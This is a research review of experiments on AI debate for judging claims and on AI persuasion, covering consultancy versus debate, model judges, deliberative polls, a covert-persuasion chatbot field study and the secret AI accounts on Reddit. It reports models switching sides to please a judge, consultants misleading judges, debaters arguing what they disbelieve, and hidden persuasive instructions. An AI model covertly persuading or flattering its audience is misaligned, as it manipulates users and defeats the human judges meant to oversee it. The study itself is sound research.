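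The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One of the specific questions is about American policy in the 1970s. The answer counted as correct is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. A person who thinks these aircraft never worked will naturally prefer the wrong answer.

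Participants first chose between the general statements, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence. Next, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words and no information about the participant's beliefs. Finally, participants chose between the specific statements again. In the consultancy version, one copy of Claude argued for an assigned statement, and the participant could ask Claude questions.

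The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The 507 took part in five versions of the experiment. The table covers the two basic versions. Two others added group discussion, and one tested a related question after the debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
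| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Moved from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Moved from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (P = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). Both formats corrected about a fifth of the judges, but consultancy misled slightly more than it corrected. It also raised judges' confidence the most, though it did not improve their accuracy.

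The answer key is less trustworthy than the one for the COVID-19 claims. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, but no specialist checked the finished pairs. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater on the correct side says the American ban began in 1973 and Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. On those dates, the ban began before Concorde had a passenger market to hold back. A judge who noticed this might reasonably have rejected the official answer.

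### Why accuracy started below half

With two answers to choose from, guessing would give 50 per cent. The debate judges started at 41.3 per cent because the researchers had written the false statements to appeal to people with the false general belief. Of the 92 judges, 45 held that belief and only 20 per cent of them chose correctly, compared with 61.7 per cent of the other 47:

*(45 × 0.20 + 47 × 0.617) ÷ 92 ≈ 0.413*

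The design therefore caused the low start. This was useful because a debate can't correct people who are already right, but it makes the 16-point gain harder to interpret.

The comparison with consultancy is flawed because debate judges had more errors to correct. Only 32 of the 80 consultancy judges held the false general belief, and 37.5 per cent of those 32 chose correctly at the start. Comparing final scores partly avoids this problem. On that measure debate leads by 8.9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

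Guessing alone does not explain the judges' improvement. Because accuracy started at only 41 per cent, debates that confused everyone into guessing would have raised it to 50 per cent. But guessing would also have turned many right answers wrong, and only four of the 92 judges moved from right to wrong. If guessing explained those four moves, it would explain about six of the 19 moves from wrong to right.

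The final score of 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error for a sample of 92 is about 10 points either way. Judges who began with the false general belief improved from 20 to 44.4 per cent, but they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

In the two versions with group discussion, participants read a debate and answered again before the discussion began, so their answers add evidence about the effect of the debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one version and from 50.5 to 54.3 in the other. Neither rise was significant by itself after adjustment. Adding these participants to the original 92 gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16, and is close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 debates.

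Unlike the COVID-19 sceptics, the judges with false beliefs in these experiments started far behind the others. Debate narrowed the gap among the original 92 judges from 42 points to 26. This is better evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief, though the researchers chose unfamiliar subjects so that beliefs would be weak. People have little reason to resist correction on a question such as whether Concorde carried passengers.

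### Votes, discussions and related questions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent after. When more confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after, the study's best result for human judges.

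Voting helps only if the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. When three people judge independently and each has a chance *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability:

*3p² − 2p³*

The majority is right 65 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.6, but only 35 per cent if *p* is 0.4. The results follow the same pattern. Under weighted voting, groups in which most members started with the true general belief reached 86.1 per cent, and groups in which most started with the false one reached 44.4 per cent. The overall figure of 65.3 per cent is the average of the two, because the researchers formed equal numbers of each kind of group. The same procedure would do worse on a subject where most of the public is mistaken.

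In one version, small groups discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0 to 62.2 per cent), but their confidence rose by 5 points.

Judges' confidence was still somewhat useful for identifying correct verdicts. Among judges who had read a debate, those at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. Someone relying on such judges could act on the confident verdicts and check the rest further.

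The remaining version tested whether people had learned something general or only the answer to one question. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question afterwards. The second figure was not significantly better than guessing (adjusted P = 1.0, confidence interval 49 to 67 per cent).

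Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same as among people who answered the debated question itself. The margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points in each direction, too wide to rule out that the whole benefit was lost. The experiment therefore has not established transfer, though it is plausible in this example because anyone who accepts that Concorde was in service can work out the second answer.

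### Why model judges gained less

The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. In one set of tests, the models had only their own knowledge. In another, researchers told each model to hold the true general belief for half of its verdicts and the false one for the other half. Bold type marks significant changes.

| Judge | Own knowledge, before → after | Assigned beliefs, before → after |
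|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | **50.3% → 60.1%** |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | **53.8% → 60.9%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | **84.8% → 90.4%** | 51.5% → 52.5% |

Three much smaller open models, judging from their own knowledge, all became less accurate. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

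The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. In debates about a hidden story, by contrast, the judge can't know the answer in advance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information and less well when it must change an existing belief. Their human judges knew little about the subjects, so they were closer to the first case.

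The results for assigned beliefs are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If the model kept a false belief, the arguments may have failed to change its answer, or it may just have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was assigned. After the debates, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when the belief was false and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when it was true.

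Discussion between models did not reliably lead judges to the correct answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personal profiles, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent. The copies seem to have followed the majority, whichever side it was on.

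### Persuasion experiments and judged debates compared

In research on judged debate, consultancy most resembles a persuasion experiment because only the listener can object, and it can be just as effective at changing minds. In the COVID-19 consultancies where GPT-4o opposed the judge's first verdict, the judge switched about 60 per cent of the time. The accuracy of judged debates must therefore come from how they differ from a one-sided conversation.

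The table lists the main differences and whether any experiment described so far has varied them.

| Feature | Persuasion experiment | Judged debate | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The persuadee, by rating their own opinion | A judge, by picking a side | Inferred |
| Does an opponent reply? | Usually only the listener can object | Yes | Tested for factual questions, inferred for contested propositions |
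| Do both sides have equal length? | Often not | Usually, through word limits | Partly tested |
| Is the listener asked to be accurate? | Usually not | Yes, sometimes for a reward | Inferred |
| Can anyone check the evidence? | Rarely during the conversation | In story debates, software checks quotations | Tested for stories, inferred for politics |

The presence of an opponent is the best-tested feature of debate. On the COVID-19 claims, the same model argued about the same kind of question with and without an opponent, and debate led to fewer harmful changes of mind. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern. However, neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the opponent. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants could question the consultant but only read the debate. An opponent also brings a second set of facts, and a balanced summary of both sides might have helped as much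 as an argument between them.

Some persuasion experiments include an opposing side, but the two sides are unequal. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate ordinary people who had a few minutes to write. The AI that corrected false claims about conspiracy theories spoke only after the first AI had finished.

Length matters in both kinds of experiment. AI lost its lead over elite debaters once researchers limited its speed and the length of its arguments, though that test does not separate the two effects. In the debate training on mathematics problems, the critic won by writing more until it was given a word limit. Equal word limits remove this advantage, but they may handicap the side whose case takes longer to explain.

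No experiment here gave the same arguments to two groups and asked only one for the right answer, so none directly measured how much asking people to be accurate protects them. The quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggests that asking is not enough, since Claude misled even people who earned money for correct answers. The COVID-19 judges also knew their task was to decide what was true, but a misleading consultant still talked them out of half of their correct verdicts.

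The effect of having a judge decide is just as uncertain. A judge can find in favour of a side without adopting its view, and may be less defensive than someone whose own opinion is under attack. But the judges in both studies of prior belief were in much the same position as people being persuaded, since they stated what they believed, heard arguments about it, and then stated what they believed again. The difference between judging and being persuaded may be small when the question is factual, because deciding that a claim is true is the same as coming to believe it. On school uniforms, however, a person can decide that one side argued better and still disagree with it.

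The evidence on checking is the most limited and comes from the marked quotations in the story debates. The COVID-19 debaters cited web pages, but no software confirmed that the pages supported their claims, so the judges had to take the citations on trust. The debates by Carro and colleagues on scientific developments had no checking at all. Human judges still became more accurate in both studies, so debate can help without verified evidence. Checking may explain part of the difference in results, though. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time in the best story debates, 70 per cent on COVID-19 and 59 per cent on the scientific developments. But the three studies also differ in their questions, debaters and judges, and nobody has yet repeated the COVID-19 debates with sources that the judges could open.

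## Judging a debate that has no correct answer

The debates about stories and COVID-19 used questions with settled answers, so researchers could count how often the right side won. On questions of value or policy, they need a measurable substitute for the conclusion a fully informed and unbiased person would reach. Philosophers call that conclusion reflective equilibrium, and nobody can observe it.

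### Four substitutes for a correct answer

Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether the US government should pay every adult $1,000 a month, and the one in favour wins. The table gives four ways to decide whether it deserved to win.

| Standard | The debater in favour deserved to win if... |
|---|---|
| The debater's own belief | it also supports the payments when nobody has assigned it a side |
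| Argument quality | raters find its arguments clearer, more relevant and better supported than its opponent's |
| Balanced deliberation | a cross-section of the public comes to favour the payments more after studying and discussing them |
| Surviving the other side | people whom it persuades still support the payments after hearing the case against |

A model's belief is the easiest to check, since researchers can ask for its opinion. But two models may hold opposite beliefs, and by this standard both would then deserve to win. Their beliefs also depend on how developers trained them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from two national surveys of American voters to three models, each in a raw version and a version trained to be a chatbot. Most raw versions gave answers near the political centre, while the chatbot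 versions answered much as strong Democrats do. Further training could therefore change which side of the payments debate was "right" without any new fact about the payments.

Ratings of argument quality judge a debater's speech, not the proposal. In a debate over cash payments to all adults, one debater may explain clearly that the payments would cost $12,000 per adult each year, and the other may document equally clearly what the money would do for poor households. A high rating shows that a debater made a good case, but the other side may have a good case too.

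Researchers can take the answer from people who have deliberated instead of from a model, but they then have to decide whether the shift in opinion or the final opinion counts. If average support for a proposal rises from 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, discussion has moved people towards the proposal, but they still oppose it on average. Where people would disagree even after ideal reflection, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation, which implies that some debates should end without a winner.

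Whether an opinion survives the other side can be put as a fraction:

*share surviving = (rating after both sides − first rating) ÷ (rating after one side − first rating)*

If someone's support rises from 30 to 45 after the case for the payments and falls back to 40 after the case against, two-thirds of the shift remains. The result may depend on who speaks last, so half the audience should hear the two sides in the opposite order. A high fraction may also reflect stubbornness rather than a considered opinion, because a listener who ignores the second speaker scores 100 per cent.

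### Four models and a model judge

Carro and colleagues compared belief and argument quality in their 2025 paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a clear position on each. They counted the answer a model gave most often in five attempts as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

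In part of the experiment, a model could choose which side to defend. Before it chose, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to reject the model's belief. In one scenario, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution was told that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but seldom switched when they had no description. A model's choice of side is therefore a poor guide to its belief when it knows its audience, so it was sensible to measure beliefs beforehand.

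Each debater then had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which answer was right. All four models debated one another on every scenario. In the simultaneous format, the debaters wrote each round's arguments without seeing each other's, and each model defended both answers. o3 won more than 70 per cent of the time. All four models had higher Elo ratings when defending the answer they believed than when defending the other one.

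In the sequential format, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, and the first speaker could not respond to the second speaker's closing statement. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. This advantage is unrelated to either answer, so speaking order could decide a sequential debate on the monthly payments.

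Another model, GPT-5, rated the quality of the arguments. It compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which, and rated those *against* the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The debater's belief and the quality ratings therefore favoured opposite sides. The two results are compatible, because one judge chose an answer after a whole debate and the other compared single passages, but they show that who deserved to win can depend on the standard used.

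Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the case for honesty needs little evidence in these scenarios, while a debater defending dishonesty has to justify every point. In one scenario, debaters argue over whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and in another, whether a student should look up answers during an exam. Informed people hardly disagree about such questions, so they are also not contested propositions in the sense used here.

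### Whether the result shows that lies are harder to defend

From the debaters' greater success with their own beliefs, Carro and colleagues infer support for the premise behind debate. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. To lie is to defend something one believes to be false, whether or not it is false.
2. A model believes the answer that it gives consistently.
3. A debater defending the opposite answer is therefore lying, and an opponent who exposes its errors is refuting a lie.
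4. Models won more often when they defended what they believed.
5. So lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Philosophers disagree about the definition in the first step, and some hold that a statement must actually be false to be a lie. The choice of definition matters because the original premise was supposed to help a judge find the truth. An advantage for sincere debaters would do that only if their beliefs tended to be true, since it would also help a sincere but mistaken model win. The researchers themselves say that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one.

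The second step relies on a measure of belief that the researchers call relatively weak. Their instructions ruled out neutral answers, so a model with no settled view still had to take a position, and repeating that position five times would have counted as a belief. The third step is doubtful too, because a debater with an assigned side is less like a liar than like a barrister, whom everyone expects to argue for the client.

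The biggest problem is in the fourth step, because the judge may have caused the pattern. In the simultaneous debates, every model defended both answers to every question. Yet on a typical question, the judge chose the same answer 84.5 per cent of the time, regardless of which model defended it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior belief played a substantial part.

A judge like this can make sincerity look persuasive when it isn't. Suppose the judge picks its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time, and a debater shares that preference on 80 per cent of the questions. If the debater argues equally well on both sides, its win rate when defending its own belief will be:

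*0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71*

It would win 71 per cent of the time when arguing for its own belief and 29 per cent when arguing against it. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, but the four debaters shared many priorities. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. A judge trained in a similar way may well have agreed with them.

The debaters' instructions also described a judge who was likely to reject the model's belief, but the real judge had no such persona and was told to be objective. A case for revenge written to please a vindictive listener might put off a neutral one. This would lower the win rate of the side the model disbelieved, for reasons unrelated to lying.

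Evidence from people supports the inference less. Jones and colleagues found that human advisers who had to argue against their own initial answer were no less successful overall. This gives no sign that disbelief makes a human advocate easier to beat, though the result may not extend to moral dilemmas because the questions in the study had correct answers.

A model judge may also respond to different arguments than a human judge would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that purely emotional appeals succeeded with people 42 per cent of the time and with models 24 per cent. Appeals that included the speaker's authority or expertise worked better on models than on people. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) finds that models are more receptive to left-leaning users, even when two users on opposite sides compete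 in the same conversation. In a debate on the monthly payments, such a judge may favour one side before anyone has spoken. A better test of the inference would use human judges, record their beliefs before the debate, and check whether sincere debaters still had an advantage with judges who disagreed with them.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about a question if people had time to study it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then repeat the survey.

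In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) judge chatbots' influence by comparing it with how opinions change in deliberative polls. They argue that people who disagree about which way opinion on taxes should move may still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change it. Participants also learn about the subject and are free to accept or reject the reasons they hear.

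The researchers took 65 proposals, including the $1,000 monthly payments, a wealth tax and fines for not voting, from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half of the proposals concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

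The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. In the policy discussions, their only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants received a suggested opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (P = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (P = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice does not explain it. The six models had similar influence, although participants liked some far more than others.

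The chatbots, however, did not bring people's views closer together. The standard deviation of people's ratings on the 0 to 10 scale fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. That rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (P = 0.07), so it is unclear whether the conversations drove people apart. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots agree with their users more than political opponents would, but did not test this. Another possibility is that people soften their views when they meet fellow citizens with opposing ones, which they cannot do by talking to a chatbot.

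Even if chatbots matched the poll on most proposals, they could still move opinion on a particular one, such as the monthly payments, in the opposite direction. A mismatch would not prove that the chatbot was at fault, since it might have supplied a relevant fact that the poll's participants never heard. The researchers recommend examining each mismatch individually and advise against training models to match the polls.

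The standard has its own weaknesses. Experts choose the briefing material, and no selection is free of bias. The participants were all American, and people from other political traditions might not accept this kind of deliberation as the proper test. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed, but the poll on monthly payments dates from 2019, before the US government sent pandemic relief payments to most households.

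These results come from chatbots that discussed a subject rather than trying to win a debate. A model that argues whichever side it is assigned cannot match the polls on both sides of the same proposal. Researchers could use the benchmark to assess a whole debate by checking whether listeners who heard both sides moved in the same direction as people who had deliberated. Hewitt and colleagues did not include such debates.

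### Hearing both sides

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged factual claims more accurately with two opposing advisers than with one. No published experiment appears to have had two AI advocates argue opposite sides of a pure value question before a person and then measured that person's views.

The closest study is a persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which 1,523 Americans considered one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, software randomly assigned them to a chatbot told to argue the conservative or the liberal side, a chatbot left to discuss the subject naturally, a chatbot told to present both sides, or no conversation. The conversations lasted three minutes, and participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

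| Chatbot's instructions | Odds of a conservative answer, relative to the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Argue the conservative side | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Argue the liberal side | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

The baseline combines people who had no conversation with those who heard both sides. One-sided chatbots moved people in the direction the researchers chose. The balanced chatbot made no detectable difference: the odds of a conservative answer were 1.03 times those with no conversation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.27. If half of the participants would have given the conservative answer without a conversation, the interval implies that between 46 and 56 per cent would give it after a balanced one.

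This suggests that balance removes most of the average persuasive effect, but it doesn't show how two opposing advocates would affect opinions. A single model summarised both cases, so neither side had a speaker trying to win or expose the other's weak points. The researchers also recorded opinions only after the conversation, so they would have missed equal shifts in opposite directions.

Two advocates might not cancel each other out, because one may be stronger. If the effects in the table simply combined, a person who heard both would have odds of

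*2.16 × 0.65 ≈ 1.40*

and would end up more likely to give the conservative answer. The estimate is imprecise, and different models argued the two sides. The imbalance that Chen and colleagues found ran in the other political direction. Giving both sides equal time would not remove a difference in their arguments, their skill or their listeners' receptiveness.

Opposing advocates could also push people apart. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants changed their views less when the chatbot argued against their own party. If the same happened with two advocates, Democrats and Republicans would each finish closer to their own party's position, and the average could stay the same. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

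In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before a group discussion, and those whose chatbot opposed their view changed their opinions more than those who talked to other kinds of chatbot. This shows that the opposing case had some influence, but not that people's new opinions were better.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their views on one of three subjects, including universal basic income, a policy much like the monthly payments. After reading three messages from their peers, they moved slightly towards more balanced positions on average, though regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The researchers also had language models imitate each participant, but the models reproduced the changes of opinion poorly, which is a reason not to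 replace human listeners with simulated ones.

An experiment could assign people to hear an AI argue for the monthly payments, an AI argue against them, both in either order, or neither. Comparing the groups' ratings would show whether opposition cancels persuasion. To find out whether opposition improves judgment, the researchers would also need to test something besides which way opinions shift, such as whether people know what the payments would cost and can state the best argument for the side they reject.

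## How long the effects last and whether they appear in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far recorded people's opinions within minutes of a conversation, and the shifts they found may fade within weeks. Even a lasting shift matters in practice only if people have persuasive conversations with AI outside experiments. Researchers have since run follow-up surveys to see how quickly the effects fade, and a field experiment to see how large they are when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

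### After one month and after ten

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the British study to rate a policy again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about it. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

The expert study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone who had been on the receiving end of a conversation, including the control groups. Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, a median of ten months later. The table gives the persuasive effects, in percentage points, for conversations where people rated the policy both times.

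| Persuader | Straight after | At the follow-up | 95% confidence interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| **AI's lead** | **5.6** | **1.5** | **0.5 to 2.4** |

About 14 per cent of AI's effect and 5 per cent of humans' effect remained, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that AI's effects fade more slowly. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision.

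Most of the fading seems to happen early. If about 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, as in the first month of the British study, the share left after ten months would be:

*0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001*

That is almost nothing, whereas a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the expert study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and policies, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts well after the rest has gone.

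Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the other 11 points, some of which may have reflected politeness. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, although people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to AI or to a human.

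Corrections of false beliefs may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction persisted two months later. Perhaps people retain a fact that undermines a specific claim more easily than a general case for a policy, which news and conversation keep bringing back into question. None of the experiments covered in this report compared the two directly.

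### A chatbot with a hidden aim

The field experiment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They built a chatbot service with the usual features of ChatGPT, such as web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone had the ordinary version for four weeks, to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks:

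- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

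The chatbot had hidden instructions to bring up basic income only after a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, but participants chose what to talk about.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because persuasion had a good chance of working on it: few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. They measured opinion with three questions, including one about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month.

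| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in people taking the chatbot's side on the $1,500 payment | 1 pp (not significant) | 21 pp |
| Who chose the subject? | The participant | The researchers |
| When did people give their opinion? | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

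The hidden effect was only just statistically significant, on a test that looked only for movement in the chatbot's direction. Velez and colleagues compare its size to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people view a candidate. Weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

In a separate test, the two models behind the service both shifted opinion on basic income in a single conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, so a lack of persuasive ability can't explain the result.

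### Frequency, attention and choice

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never saw it mentioned.

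To estimate the effect on people who did meet the argument, the researchers divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people reached, which was 51 percentage points:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

This calculation assumes that the instructions affected only people who encountered the argument. The result is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity is at most part of the explanation.

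The arguments were also easy to miss. In a typical conversation where the hidden chatbot mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words in the middle of a discussion about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition did not make up for this. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

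In a smaller experiment on the same service, before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had similar instructions, either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the hidden effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that gentle persuasion has more effect when people are told what to discuss, although the comparison is imperfect because the subjects differed.

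Timing exaggerates the gap between the two main results. People rated basic income straight after the open conversation, whereas days or weeks could have passed since the hidden chatbot last mentioned it. Among people with whom the hidden chatbot had an opening to raise the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually encountering the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is consistent with the effect fading, although these people were not a random subset. If the effect of the open conversation fell to 40 per cent of its initial size after a month, as in the British study, it would also be about 0.14, still four times the main estimate for the hidden chatbot. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden chatbot's effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

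A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and say it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it about as much as the control group had.

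### Whether the laboratory overstates AI's influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that people are easier to persuade in the laboratory because they have already agreed to pay attention. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertisements for the American midterm elections of November 2026, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them gained a real audience.

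The election result is weak evidence. AI-generated advertisements are not conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli's figures for campaigns that used chatbots to text voters are more relevant. In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied at all. If each of those voters had moved as far as people did in the open conversation about basic income, the average effect on everyone targeted would have been:

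*share who engage × effect on those who engage = 0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.4 percentage points*

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may not hold such demanding conversations outside a survey. People also discuss politics with chatbots less often than one might expect from the experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

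One reply to the sceptics is that even an effect of a fraction of a point could decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that their chatbot had only cautious instructions, and a company might achieve larger effects by training a model for persuasion or using it on people who had trusted it for years. Simon considers getting people's attention the main obstacle, but cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Repeated conversations might also sustain effects that fade after one, but the expert study did not test this.

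Linch adds that laboratory experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers work under ethical limits that a manipulator would ignore. His main example is an experiment that ignored some of those limits.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers described their preliminary results in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), and asked the forum's moderators not to name them.

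The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the poster's likely age, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
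| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The forum posters were not in a paid survey and did not know they were part of an experiment, so the result is serious evidence against the claim that AI persuades only in the laboratory. But they had asked strangers to change their minds, so they gave the arguments the attention that the chatbot in the field experiment could not get. The two results are therefore compatible. Knowing the poster's traits made almost no difference, as in most of the larger studies of personalization.

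The comparison with humans is less reliable than the size of the gap suggests. The researchers randomly assigned posts only among versions of the AI, then compared the results with comments that human users had chosen to write. They also discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. A delta can mean that someone reconsidered only part of a view, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

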